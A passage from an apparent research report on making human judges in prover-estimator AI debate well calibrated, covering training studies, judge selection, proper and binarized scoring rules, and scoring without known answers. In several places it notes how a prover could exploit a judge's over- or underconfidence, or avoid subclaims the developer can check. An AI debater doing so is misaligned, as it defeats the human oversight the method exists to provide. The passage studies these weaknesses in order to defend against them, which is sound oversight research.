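| Hard, calibration curve | 56%, 58% | 75%, 69% | 19, 11 points |
| Hard, lecture | 57%, 71% | 75%, 90% | 18, 18 points |
| Hard, neither | 58%, 60% | 77%, 77% | 19, 17 points |
| Easy, calibration curve | 73%, 75% | 77%, 72% | 4, −2 points |
| Easy, lecture | 74%, 81% | 78%, 92% | 4, 11 points |
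| Easy, neither | 75%, 79% | 80%, 82% | 5, 2 points |

The lecture made the students much better at recognising periods, but it raised their confidence at least as much as their accuracy. On the hard slides their resolution rose from 0.054 to 0.092 but they stayed as overconfident as before, and on the easy slides they became more overconfident. The students who discussed their calibration curves became less overconfident without getting better at telling one period from another.

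The lecture nevertheless improved the overall score on the hard slides more. After training, the Brier score was 0.233 for the lecture group and 0.259 for the calibration group, who had discussed their curves. Answering 0.5 for every slide would have scored 0.25, so the calibration group would still have done better that way. Their score had improved from 0.293, but they didn't know enough about art to score well, even by expressing their doubt honestly.

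An AI debate may affect a judge in much the same way as the lecture. The debaters tell the judge a lot about the subject, which could make the judge better at recognising true subclaims but also too sure of the result. A developer would miss this by testing judges on subclaims they had not yet heard arguments about, so the test should measure calibration after the debate.

### Learning to doubt, or learning when to doubt

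Performance feedback might work just by making people less confident about everything. In Stone and Opel's experiment, the students who discussed their curves were at first overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and 4 points on the easy ones. Their average confidence then fell by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 or 5 on the easy ones. If they had learned to recognise when they were guessing, it would have fallen far more on the hard slides than on the easy ones.

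Kelly and Mandel's study supports the same conclusion. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course that lasts three to four hours, includes six calibration tests with feedback, and teaches several techniques. In one, the equivalent bet, a person who has said they are 80% confident in an answer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000, being right or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. Someone who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. In another, the premortem, people assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

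Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about the populations of large cities, and estimated 20 populations by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Averaged over both tests, only about 56% of the ranges contained the right figure, so the analysts were overconfident by 34 points. On the true-or-false statements, which drew on the same knowledge, they were underconfident by 12 points.

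The course made the analysts more underconfident on the true-or-false statements, even though it made their ranges much better calibrated. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other. If the course had taught people to judge how much they knew, they should have become more confident where they had been underconfident. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it instead made everybody less confident. They note that the course covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and that people doing the premortem look only for reasons to doubt an answer.

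The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened without the course. But practice and luck would not easily explain why the analysts became more cautious on a task where they were already too cautious. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 80% to 76%, which would have reduced their underconfidence if they had stayed equally confident.

Training of this kind could help or harm a judge of subclaims, depending on which way the judge errs. Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in intelligence work, since it leads to timid reports instead of unwarranted certainty. In prover-estimator debate it can be just as harmful, because the prover can exploit an error in either direction. The Canadian analysts' average underconfidence of about 0.076 would be worth nearly five times the honest payoff of 1/64 in the earlier two-round example, if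 the prover could predict whether the judge would lean above or below 0.5.

### Whether training carries over and lasts

Better calibration on one task often fails to carry over to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. *Enhancing Calibration* (Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein, 1986) found in a reading experiment that feedback from a first test helped people predict how they would do on a second, but only modestly, and only if both tests drew on closely related knowledge and ways of thinking.

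This suggests that a developer should train judges on subclaims from the same fields and kinds of argument as the ones they will judge. General knowledge quizzes are easy to write and have certain answers, but they may mostly teach people to be calibrated on quizzes. Subclaims from real arguments are more useful, though someone has to establish whether each one is true before the judge can get feedback.

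These experiments also provide little evidence about whether the benefit lasts for months. Stone and Opel tested their students again within the same two-hour session and let them keep their calibration curves and notes. Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test a median of one day after the course. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in their 1981 review that training can improve calibration only to a limited extent.

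Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. For example, feedback can mislead a judge when the subclaims are not independent. If the laboratory report in the earlier example turned out to be worthless, a trainer who plotted the ten answers on a curve would tell the judge to be much less confident, even if 0.8 was a sensible judgement. Feedback, like a test of calibration, therefore has to draw on many separate arguments.

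### Ability, open-mindedness and numeracy

People differ a good deal in calibration before any training. About a third of the participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments already appeared to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks. A developer who could recognise such people in advance would need to provide less training and make fewer corrections.

The best evidence on which judges might be well calibrated comes from a tournament in which people forecast world events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. People's forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent. Those who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to be more accurate. So did people trained in probabilistic reasoning, and people who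 worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

These findings are about accuracy, which combines calibration with resolution. Political knowledge may improve accuracy mainly through resolution, as the art history lecture did in Stone and Opel's experiment. Similarly, the senior Canadian analysts were better than the junior ones at telling which events would happen (areas under the ROC curve of 0.951 and 0.909), but the two groups showed no detectable difference in underconfidence.

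The participants in the tournament were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Differences in ability usually predict less within such a group than among people in general, so ability might matter more in a pool of ordinary applicants. But it might matter less for subclaims that need special training to understand, because a clever forecaster who can't read a proof can't tell whether its steps are valid.

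Open-mindedness could affect calibration directly. Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. If Koriat and colleagues are right that people are overconfident because they overlook reasons against their answers, people with this habit should be less overconfident. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind before accepting it, could also help, since people tend to move on quickly from answers that feel right. But thinking of objections can also make a person doubt a correct answer, as the premortem may have done to Kelly and Mandel's analysts.

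Numeracy, or skill with numbers, may help people express a belief as a probability. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman's Dutch survey, visual response scales helped people with weak number skills most, which suggests that some of their difficulty was in reporting a probability rather than forming a belief. Improving the response form might therefore help as much as choosing more numerate judges. Numeracy probably matters more when judges have to combine several probabilities or account for how common something is.

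A study of any of these traits can mislead if it uses only hard questions. Suppose one group is 10 points less confident than another on every question, but both know the same amount. The less confident group will look better calibrated on hard questions, where most people are overconfident, and worse on easy ones, where most people are underconfident. A trait that predicts calibration on hard questions could therefore just be a tendency to give lower probabilities, and a study would need to include easy questions as well to find out.

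### Choosing judges by a test

The most direct way to find calibrated judges is to test them. The difficulty is that the people who do best on a test are partly lucky, and will tend to do less well on the next one. Take an invented pool of applicants who are overconfident by 10 points on average. Their long-run overconfidence has a standard deviation of 7 points. Each takes a quiz of 50 independent questions and gets about 70% right. Luck alone then gives the result of one quiz a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The best guess at an applicant's long-run overconfidence is

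$$\text{pool average}+r\times(\text{quiz result}-\text{pool average})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the results when the same people take two such quizzes. It equals the variance of the long-run differences divided by the total variance, here 49/(49 + 42), or about 0.54. An applicant who shows no overconfidence at all on the quiz can therefore be expected to be overconfident by about 4.6 points in the long run. With 200 questions, $r$ rises to about 0.82 and the expected figure falls to 1.8 points.

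Longer tests take a lot of time when the questions are real subclaims. If each subclaim took 11 minutes to judge, like a session in the COVID-19 experiment, 200 would take about 37 hours. Results would still vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 3 points, twice the honest payoff of 1/64. A test of that length can exclude badly calibrated applicants but cannot certify anyone to the precision that prover-estimator debate might need. A developer could get an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen judges are by selecting them on one set of subclaims and measuring them on a fresh set.

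The developer also has to decide which score to select on. Suppose two applicants judge the same subclaims, with an outcome variance of 0.24. The first has a calibration error of 0.03 and a resolution of 0.12, for a Brier score of 0.15. The second has a calibration error of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.08, for a score of 0.165. If the developer can correct their probabilities from a long enough record, the scores fall to at most 0.12 and 0.16, and the first applicant's lead widens despite the worse initial calibration. It therefore makes sense to select mainly for resolution, which is hard to teach quickly, and correct calibration afterwards.

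Mandel and Barnes corrected the analysts' forecasts by multiplying the log-odds of each by 2.2, which moves 0.75 to about 0.92 and 0.9 to about 0.99. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version, which used only the nine probabilities on the analysts' own scale (turning 0.75 into 0.9, for example), reduced it to 4.6 points. Both improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the multiplier to fit the same forecasts they corrected.

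The simpler version also turns 0.9 into 1, so it is unsuitable for the steps of a long argument. Mandel and Barnes add that readers who know an analyst is cautious may already adjust for it themselves, in which case the forecast would be corrected twice. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment. Multiplying an overconfident group's log-odds by 2.2 would make its calibration much worse.

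Training could likewise start from each judge's record. A judge who is overconfident by 5 points could benefit from a session like Stone and Opel's, while one who is already well calibrated might become too cautious. Since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants gained most from their first feedback, one session on about 200 suitable subclaims might provide most of the benefit of this method. Retesting the judges some months later would be sensible, because the training experiments followed people only briefly.

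Selecting or training judges does not remove the problem that the prover chooses the subclaims. The developer would need to keep adding recent subclaims from actual debates to the test and pay experts to find out which were true.

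## Scoring rules and payments that reward honest probabilities

A developer can use past answers to correct a judge's probabilities only if the judge states what they believe. But an applicant might exaggerate to look decisive, and an analyst who has to defend a forecast might move it towards 0.5. Economists and meteorologists have therefore looked for scores, and payments based on them, under which people do best by being honest.

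### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a judge believes a subclaim to degree $p$ and reports $q$. The squared difference will be $(1-q)^2$ if the subclaim is true and $q^2$ if it is false, so the judge expects it to average

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The report $q$ does not affect $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. The judge therefore expects the best score from reporting $p$, and any other report worsens the expected score by $(q-p)^2$. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if, as here, reporting one's actual belief always gives a better expected score than any other report.

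Suppose a judge's loss is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A judge who believes 0.8 then expects a loss of 0.16 from reporting 0.8, 0.17 from reporting 0.9 and 0.20 from reporting 1. The penalty for moderate exaggeration is therefore very small. If a developer pays £10 minus £10 times the squared difference, saying 0.9 instead of 0.8 costs the judge 10p on average.

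The judge would not quickly learn from experience to avoid this. On one subclaim, 0.9 scores better than 0.8 whenever the subclaim is true, which is 80% of the time. Over ten independent subclaims of this kind, a judge who always says 0.9 beats one who always says 0.8 about 38% of the time. Over a hundred, that falls to about 8%.

Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule would not help much. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's course notes on experimental economics, shows that any other proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 penalises small misreports less than the Brier score does at some probabilities. The developer can increase the expected loss from exaggeration only by raising the payments.

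### The logarithmic and absolute-error rules

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. As a reward, it pays $\ln q$ if the subclaim is true and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is false. The expected reward is $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope, $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=p$. If a judge believes the probability is 0.8, reporting 0.9 raises the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.545, and reporting 1 makes it infinite. Healy points out that this rule can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is awkward to turn into payments.

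Proper rules also differ in how strongly they encourage people to find out more before answering. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) analyses this with an expert who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who can pay to flip it as often as they like today. In the £10 scheme above, a judge who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain £1.60 by looking up the answer, and will look it up if they would accept less than £1.60 for the effort.

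A rule that pays 1 minus the absolute difference between the outcome and the report isn't proper. For a belief $p$ and a report $q$, its expected payment is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. If the belief is 0.8, this is 0.68 for an honest report, 0.74 for a report of 0.9 and 0.80 for a report of 1. Raising the report by 0.1 gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.1 if it is false, so anyone who thinks it more likely true than false does best to report 1, and anyone who thinks it more likely false does best to report 0.

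The payoff at the end of prover-estimator debate is also a simple difference, but it doesn't reward extreme reports, because the prover sees the estimator's probability before calling it too high or too low. If the prover spots an error of 0.1, the error lowers the estimator's payoff by 0.1 on average, ten times as much as it would under the Brier score.

### Aversion to risk

The proof for the Brier score assumes that the judge wants the highest average payment. Suppose the payment is £100 minus £100 times the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false). A judge who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports it gets £96 if the subclaim is true and £36 if it is false, for an average of £84. Reporting 0.5 guarantees £75. Many people would accept a lower average to reduce the risk, so they would report a probability between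 0.5 and 0.8.

For example, if the judge's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the judge does best by reporting about 0.74 for a belief of 0.8 and just under 0.90 for a belief of 0.95. If the judge believes each of 20 independent steps with probability 0.95, multiplying the reports would give 0.11 instead of 0.36.

Risk aversion can also hide overconfidence. The same judge would report 0.80 for a belief of 0.87, so if 80% of such subclaims were true, the judge would look perfectly calibrated until the payment changed.

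Healy describes three ways to deal with risk aversion. The developer can keep the payments small, because people mind small gambles less; estimate each person's risk aversion and correct for it; or pay in chances of winning a prize.

### Paying in chances of a prize

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) give the judge a fixed prize if their error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize (or nothing) otherwise. If the error is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if false), and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of winning the larger prize is 1 minus the squared difference. The table shows this chance for a judge who thinks a subclaim has a 0.8 probability of being true.

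| Report | Chance of the prize if true | Chance if false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

There are only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the larger one should choose the report that gives the best overall chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Smith. Hossain and Okui found in experiments that people's reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic scoring rule, where the Brier score determines the amount of money paid. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh got the same result in *Replication* (2020), where each person faced only one of the two rules.

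The binarized rule requires people to combine two chances of winning, one if the subclaim is true and one if it is false, into a single overall chance. Someone who looks at the two separately may notice that changing their report from 0.8 to 0.5 more than doubles the chance of winning if the subclaim is false, and lowers it by only 21 percentage points if the subclaim is true.

### What happens when people see the incentives

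Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the researchers told participants the chance that it was red, such as eight in ten. Participants then reported the chance of red, with $8 at stake. Because participants had been told the correct answer, the researchers counted any other report as false.

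All participants read that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| Further information | False reports | When the right answer was 0.5 | When it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
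| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

Showing people the chances of winning roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Among the people shown these chances, the average false report was 0.167 away from the right answer, and when the right answer was not 0.5, more than half of the false reports lay between it and 0.5. Another group began with no further information but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

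Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since people's choices between gambles did not predict their false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the false reports away from 0.5 came from failing to combine the two chances, which the calculator did for people. Another 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish for a reasonable chance of winning either way. One participant explained that reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning the $8 whatever the outcome. The remaining false reports would have occurred even without the numbers.

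The researchers also had 162 people choose directly from a list of paired chances like those in the table above, without asking them to state any belief. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

The same problem appeared when participants formed their own beliefs. Danz and colleagues asked 142 students how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. When students had not seen the chances of winning the payment, men rated their likelihood of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When students had seen those chances, the gap was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who explained the payments in detail could similarly miss real differences in confidence between judges.

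### Replies and later tests

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found far fewer false reports than the Pittsburgh experiment did. People answered some questions alone and some in pairs, and the researchers read the pairs' chat messages to learn what they believed. Under the binarized rule, with the chances of winning shown on screen, 96.6% of people answering alone reported correctly when the right answer was 60%, and 84.8% did when it was 50%. Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused some of the false reports there, because participants clicked on a slider instead of typing a number, and the right answer may have been too small to notice.

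Imprecise clicking can't explain the whole result. The group that saw no chances of winning used the same slider and gave far fewer false reports. Even when Danz and colleagues allowed errors of up to 5 percentage points, 40.6% of the reports away from 0.5 were false in the group that saw the chances. Healy and Kagel's easy questions also had right answers of 50% and 60%, so a pull towards 50% could have changed the reports only slightly. Their online replication suggests that the effect depends on the interface, though they caution that it differed from the original in many ways. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards 0.5 in their *Replication Report*, but they reanalysed the original data and so did not test whether it occurs with other screens.

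Healy and Kagel also tried a binarized version of the absolute-error rule, under which people who believed 60% had a better chance of winning if they reported 100%. Of those answering alone, 89.8% reported 60% anyway. Only four of 30 pairs had chats that showed anyone experimenting with the payments or departing from a stated belief. One pair worked out that 100% was the better report and chose it. The researchers think people may simply dislike lying. If so, honest reports under a proper rule are weak evidence that the rule made people honest.

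Complicated payments may therefore add little to a plain request for an honest answer. In a review in *Experimental Methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) concluded that complex methods do not systematically outperform unpaid questions. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison in which the binarized rule did poorly with people at every level of numeracy, and simply asking did about as well or better. But Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were more accurate than unpaid ones.

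Healy and Kagel recommend a price list instead. The list has one row for each percentage from 1 to 100, and in each row the judge chooses between a prize if the subclaim is true and a lottery that gives the same prize with that percentage chance. A judge who believes 0.8 prefers the bet on the subclaim in rows below 80 and the lottery in rows above it. The researcher pays according to the judge's choice in one row picked at random. This resembles the equivalent bet that Kelly and Mandel's analysts learned, and the judge never has to combine two chances. But a false report lowers the chance of winning only half as much as under the binarized rule. Saying 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers it by half a percentage point.

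Explaining a price list might also confuse people. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling participants about the incentives in a closely related method increased false reports, because participants misunderstood the incentives. Healy and Kagel suggest explaining the list in the instructions but leaving the details off the screen where people answer.

The safest course for a developer may be to use a proper rule, tell judges truthfully that honest reports maximise their expected payment or chance of winning, and give the details to anyone who asks. One of the 60 participants in Pittsburgh who saw only that statement asked for the details. The developer should also check what number the response form suggests. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that an uninformative default created by a question's design changed people's reports, even under suitable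 incentives.

### Judges with a stake in the verdict

The binarized rule works only if winning the prize matters as much to the judge when the subclaim is true as when it is false. *Identification of misreported beliefs (2021)* notes that researchers regard this requirement as perhaps the biggest pitfall in paying people to report their beliefs. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case will lose a bonus if the panel was carrying current, which would make the prize worth twice as much to her. If she thinks the subclaim is 80% likely, her best report is about 0.89, because a higher report improves her chance of winning when the prize is worth more to her.

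A judge may also care about the effect of her report. Suppose the same judge gets no bonus but would like her company to reject the claim, and each 0.1 she takes off her report is worth 20p to her. In the £10 scheme, she does best to report 0.7, which gains her 20p and costs her 10p on average. Doubling the payment would halve the distortion, but no affordable payment would remove it if she cared a great deal about the verdict. It would be better to choose judges with nothing at stake, or to hide from them which side a subclaim helps.

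Paying people for their beliefs can affect their other decisions. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* cites a 2009 experiment in which such payments changed how people played a repeated game. In a debate, the judge might be allowed to pass difficult subclaims to an expert. Under the £10 scheme, a judge expects £9.10 for a subclaim they think is 90% likely to be true, but only £7.50 for one they think is 50% likely. If the developer replaced each subclaim sent to the expert, the judge would have a reason to send too many, hoping for replacements they were more certain about.

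### Prizes for the best score

A proper score stops rewarding honesty if only the top scorer gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 90%, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%.

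The temptation to exaggerate grows with the number of competitors. Suppose 20 applicants take a test with ten independent subclaims, all believe each subclaim has a 0.8 probability of being true, and only the best scorer gets the job. If everybody is honest, they all tie, and each has a 5% chance of getting the job. If one applicant says 0.9 every time and the rest stay honest, that applicant wins if at least nine subclaims are true, which has a probability of about 38%. A developer who selects judges by their test scores runs this kind of contest and may hire the people most willing to exaggerate.

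This happens in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games by modelling both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project gave special status to the top 2% of its forecasters, which might have contributed to overconfidence in their near-certain forecasts, though other causes could explain it. The same motive might explain why offering a prize slightly increased overconfidence among the Konstanz students.

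Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can always make honesty strictly best only if it uses chance to pick its winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and her opponent's. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. The drawback is that the winner of a single lottery is almost random.

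Holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries makes the better forecaster more likely to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's probabilities for the others, and this condition often fails for subclaims from the same argument. Paying every judge according to their own score avoids the problem, although the developer still has to decide whom to hire.

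### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, even when the belief is wrong. If only 76% of the subclaims a judge puts at 0.9 are true, she expects a Brier score of 0.09 but gets about 0.20. Reporting 0.76 would have given her 0.18, but she has no reason to report it while she believes 0.9.

An honest probability can still be inaccurate. In Healy and Kagel's harder questions, pairs saw two marbles drawn from a jar and had to work out the chance that it was the red jar. More than 90% got it wrong under every method of payment, and their chats suggested confusion and mistakes rather than attempts to manipulate the payment.

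Payment can still improve calibration indirectly, by giving judges a reason to check a subclaim or study their past results. Paying judges and correcting their probabilities both require someone to find out which subclaims were true.

If the developer corrects the probabilities, the payment should depend on the judge's original report. Suppose the correction turns 0.9 into 0.76, and the developer pays according to the corrected figure. A judge who knows this and believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report a higher number that the correction will lower to 0.9, so the correction would no longer remove her overconfidence.

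## Scoring probabilities when the true answer is unknown

Every score and payment described so far requires knowing whether the subclaim was true. AI debate is meant for questions where this is hard to find out, so a developer will often have no true answer to compare with a judge's probability. The developer can instead test judges on subclaims with known answers, or compare their probabilities with the verdicts of experts who may be wrong or with the answers of other judges. Each method depends on an assumption that the developer can only partly check.

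### Subclaims with known answers

The simplest method is to mix subclaims with known answers into a judge's work without telling the judge which they are. These seeded subclaims might concern the wording of a quotation, the output of a short program, or a step in a proof that a computer has checked. The developer scores the judge on the seeded subclaims and assumes that the judge is equally well calibrated on the others.

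Judges' calibration on seeds, the subclaims whose answers are known, can differ from their calibration on other subclaims because the ones people have settled are often the easy ones. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to 200 seeds, of which 180 are true, and to 800 other subclaims, of which 600 are true. The judge is perfectly calibrated on the seeds but 15 percentage points too confident on the rest. Judges may also recognise seeds by their style and take more care over them. A prover could widen the difference by learning which kinds of subclaim the developer can check and avoiding those.

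As with training, subclaims from real debates are better than quiz questions, especially if the judge cannot look up the answers. But a reliable test needs many of them. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that about 100 resolved questions are needed to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If one subclaim in ten is a seed, a judge would have to assess 1,000 subclaims to cover 100 seeds, which would take about 180 hours at the pace of the COVID-19 experiment.

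### Expert review as an imperfect answer

A developer can avoid the difference between seeds and other subclaims by sending a random sample of the real subclaims to experts who have more time. The sample has to be random, because sending only the subclaims that judges doubted would not show how often the others were true. The physicians' X-rays had the same problem. Random selection also gives judges a reason to answer every question honestly, because any answer might be scored.

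Experts make mistakes, so treating their verdicts as the truth can make a calibrated judge look miscalibrated. Suppose experts reject 10% of true subclaims and accept 10% of false ones. If a calibrated judge gives 0.95 to a set of subclaims, the experts will accept 86% of them, and the judge will look overconfident by 9 percentage points. A judge who knew the experts' error rates and wanted a good score would report 0.86 instead.

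Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for such mistakes with a method borrowed from machine learning, where researchers often have to train models on data with wrong labels. Let $S(q,1)$ be the judge's loss for reporting $q$ when the subclaim is true, and $S(q,0)$ the loss when it is false. Let $e_1$ be the share of true subclaims that experts call false, and $e_0$ the share of false subclaims that they call true. The corrected loss after a verdict of "true" is

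$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

and after a verdict of "false" it is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

Suppose a judge reports 0.8 for a subclaim, and the verdict's error rates are both 0.1. The squared difference is 0.04 if the subclaim is true and 0.64 if it is false. After a verdict of "true", the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64)/0.8, or −0.035. After a verdict of "false", it is (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04)/0.8, or 0.715.

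| | Chance that experts say "true" (loss −0.035) | Chance that experts say "false" (loss 0.715) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaim is true | 90% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Subclaim is false | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |

The averages equal the losses the judge would have had if the experts never made mistakes. The corrected score is therefore proper, so judges again do best by reporting what they believe. The same reasoning applies to a calibration curve. If experts accept a share $s$ of the subclaims at some stated probability, the estimated share that is true is $(s-e_0)/(1-e_0-e_1)$, which turns the 86% above back into 95%.

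The corrected score is noisier than one computed from the true answers. If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 and 80% of the subclaims are true, error rates of 0.1 nearly double the variance of the score, so the developer needs nearly twice as many subclaims for the same precision. Error rates of 0.3 require about nine times as many. When the two rates add up to 1, the verdicts are independent of the truth and no correction is possible.

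The developer also has to know the error rates, presumably by testing the experts on subclaims with known answers. Suppose the developer assumes both rates are 10%, but experts accept 30% of false subclaims. A judge who gives a subclaim a probability of 0.8 and knows about this mistake gets the best expected score by reporting 0.85. For contested steps in a proof, the error rates aren't well defined until the developer chooses a standard of validity.

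Surrogate scoring also assumes that experts' mistakes are unrelated to judges' mistakes. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 subclaims, of which only 60 are true. Experts accept 54 of the true subclaims and wrongly accept 30 of the 40 false ones, so they accept 84 in all. Correcting for error rates of 0.1 turns 84% into 92.5%, which makes the judge look slightly underconfident instead of 30 points too confident.

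### Estimating error rates from agreement

Surrogate scoring can also work without experts, by using other judges' answers as the imperfect verdicts. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used this version to score people's confidence in scientific claims that nobody was going to resolve. The hard part is estimating how often the other judges are wrong without knowing the right answers.

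Liu and Chen estimate this from how often judges agree. They give each question to three people chosen at random and count how often one person says "true", how often two both say it, and how often all three do. Suppose 60% of subclaims are true, and people say "true" to 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, with independent mistakes. Then

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.60$$
$$0.6\times0.8^2+0.4\times0.3^2=0.42$$
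$$0.6\times0.8^3+0.4\times0.3^3=0.318$$

The developer sees only the totals on the right, but the three equations narrow the three unknown numbers on the left to two possible sets. The totals would be the same if 40% of subclaims were true and people said "true" to 30% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, which would make them wrong more often than right. Asking a fourth person doesn't help, since Liu and Chen prove that agreement among larger groups adds no information. To choose between the two sets, the developer has to know from another source whether more than half the subclaims are true.

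After estimating the error rates, the method uses the corrected loss to score each person's answer against another person's. If people state probabilities, the method turns each probability into a random verdict, so 0.8 becomes "true" 80% of the time. Liu and Chen prove that, with enough people and questions, answering honestly is each person's best strategy whatever the others do. This holds only if each person uses the same strategy and has the same error rates on every question.

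They tested the method on seven sets of human judgements about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. On one set of art questions, people were wrong 67% of the time when a particular one of the two answers was correct, and the method estimated 59% without using the correct answers. But it greatly underestimated the error rates for skin lesions, giving 13% and 29% when the true rates were 29% and 43%. Shared mistakes could cause such underestimates, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

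The mean squared error of the estimated Brier scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.02, so the estimate for one person was typically off by 0.04 to 0.14. This error is too large to distinguish a judge whose Brier score is 0.15 from one whose score is 0.165, but the method could still identify very bad judges.

### Peer prediction

Paying judges whenever they agree gives them a reason to hide unpopular opinions. A judge who finds a flaw that most people would miss earns more by saying that the subclaim is true. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids this by using each judge's answer to predict other people's answers and paying the judge according to how accurate the prediction is.

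In the example above, a judge whose evidence points to "true" should put the chance that the subclaim is true at 0.8, and the chance that another judge will say "true" at 0.70. If the evidence points to "false", these chances are 0.3 and 0.45. The developer asks only for the verdict, converts "true" into a prediction of 0.70 and "false" into 0.45, and scores the prediction against another judge's verdict with a proper scoring rule. A judge whose evidence points to "false" does best to say so, because 0.45 is the more accurate prediction and saying "true" would add 0.0625 to the expected squared error.

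This guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary proper score. Honesty is a judge's best choice only if the others are honest too, and the developer must know all the numbers in the example to make the conversion. In other equilibria, everybody lies in a coordinated way and nobody gains by being the only honest one. Liu and Chen cite a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

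Even when people are honest, their scores may not show who judged well. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) treats this as a separate question from whether the scoring rule rewards honesty on average. A developer who wants to choose or weight judges needs informative scores as well as the right incentives.

### Bayesian truth serum

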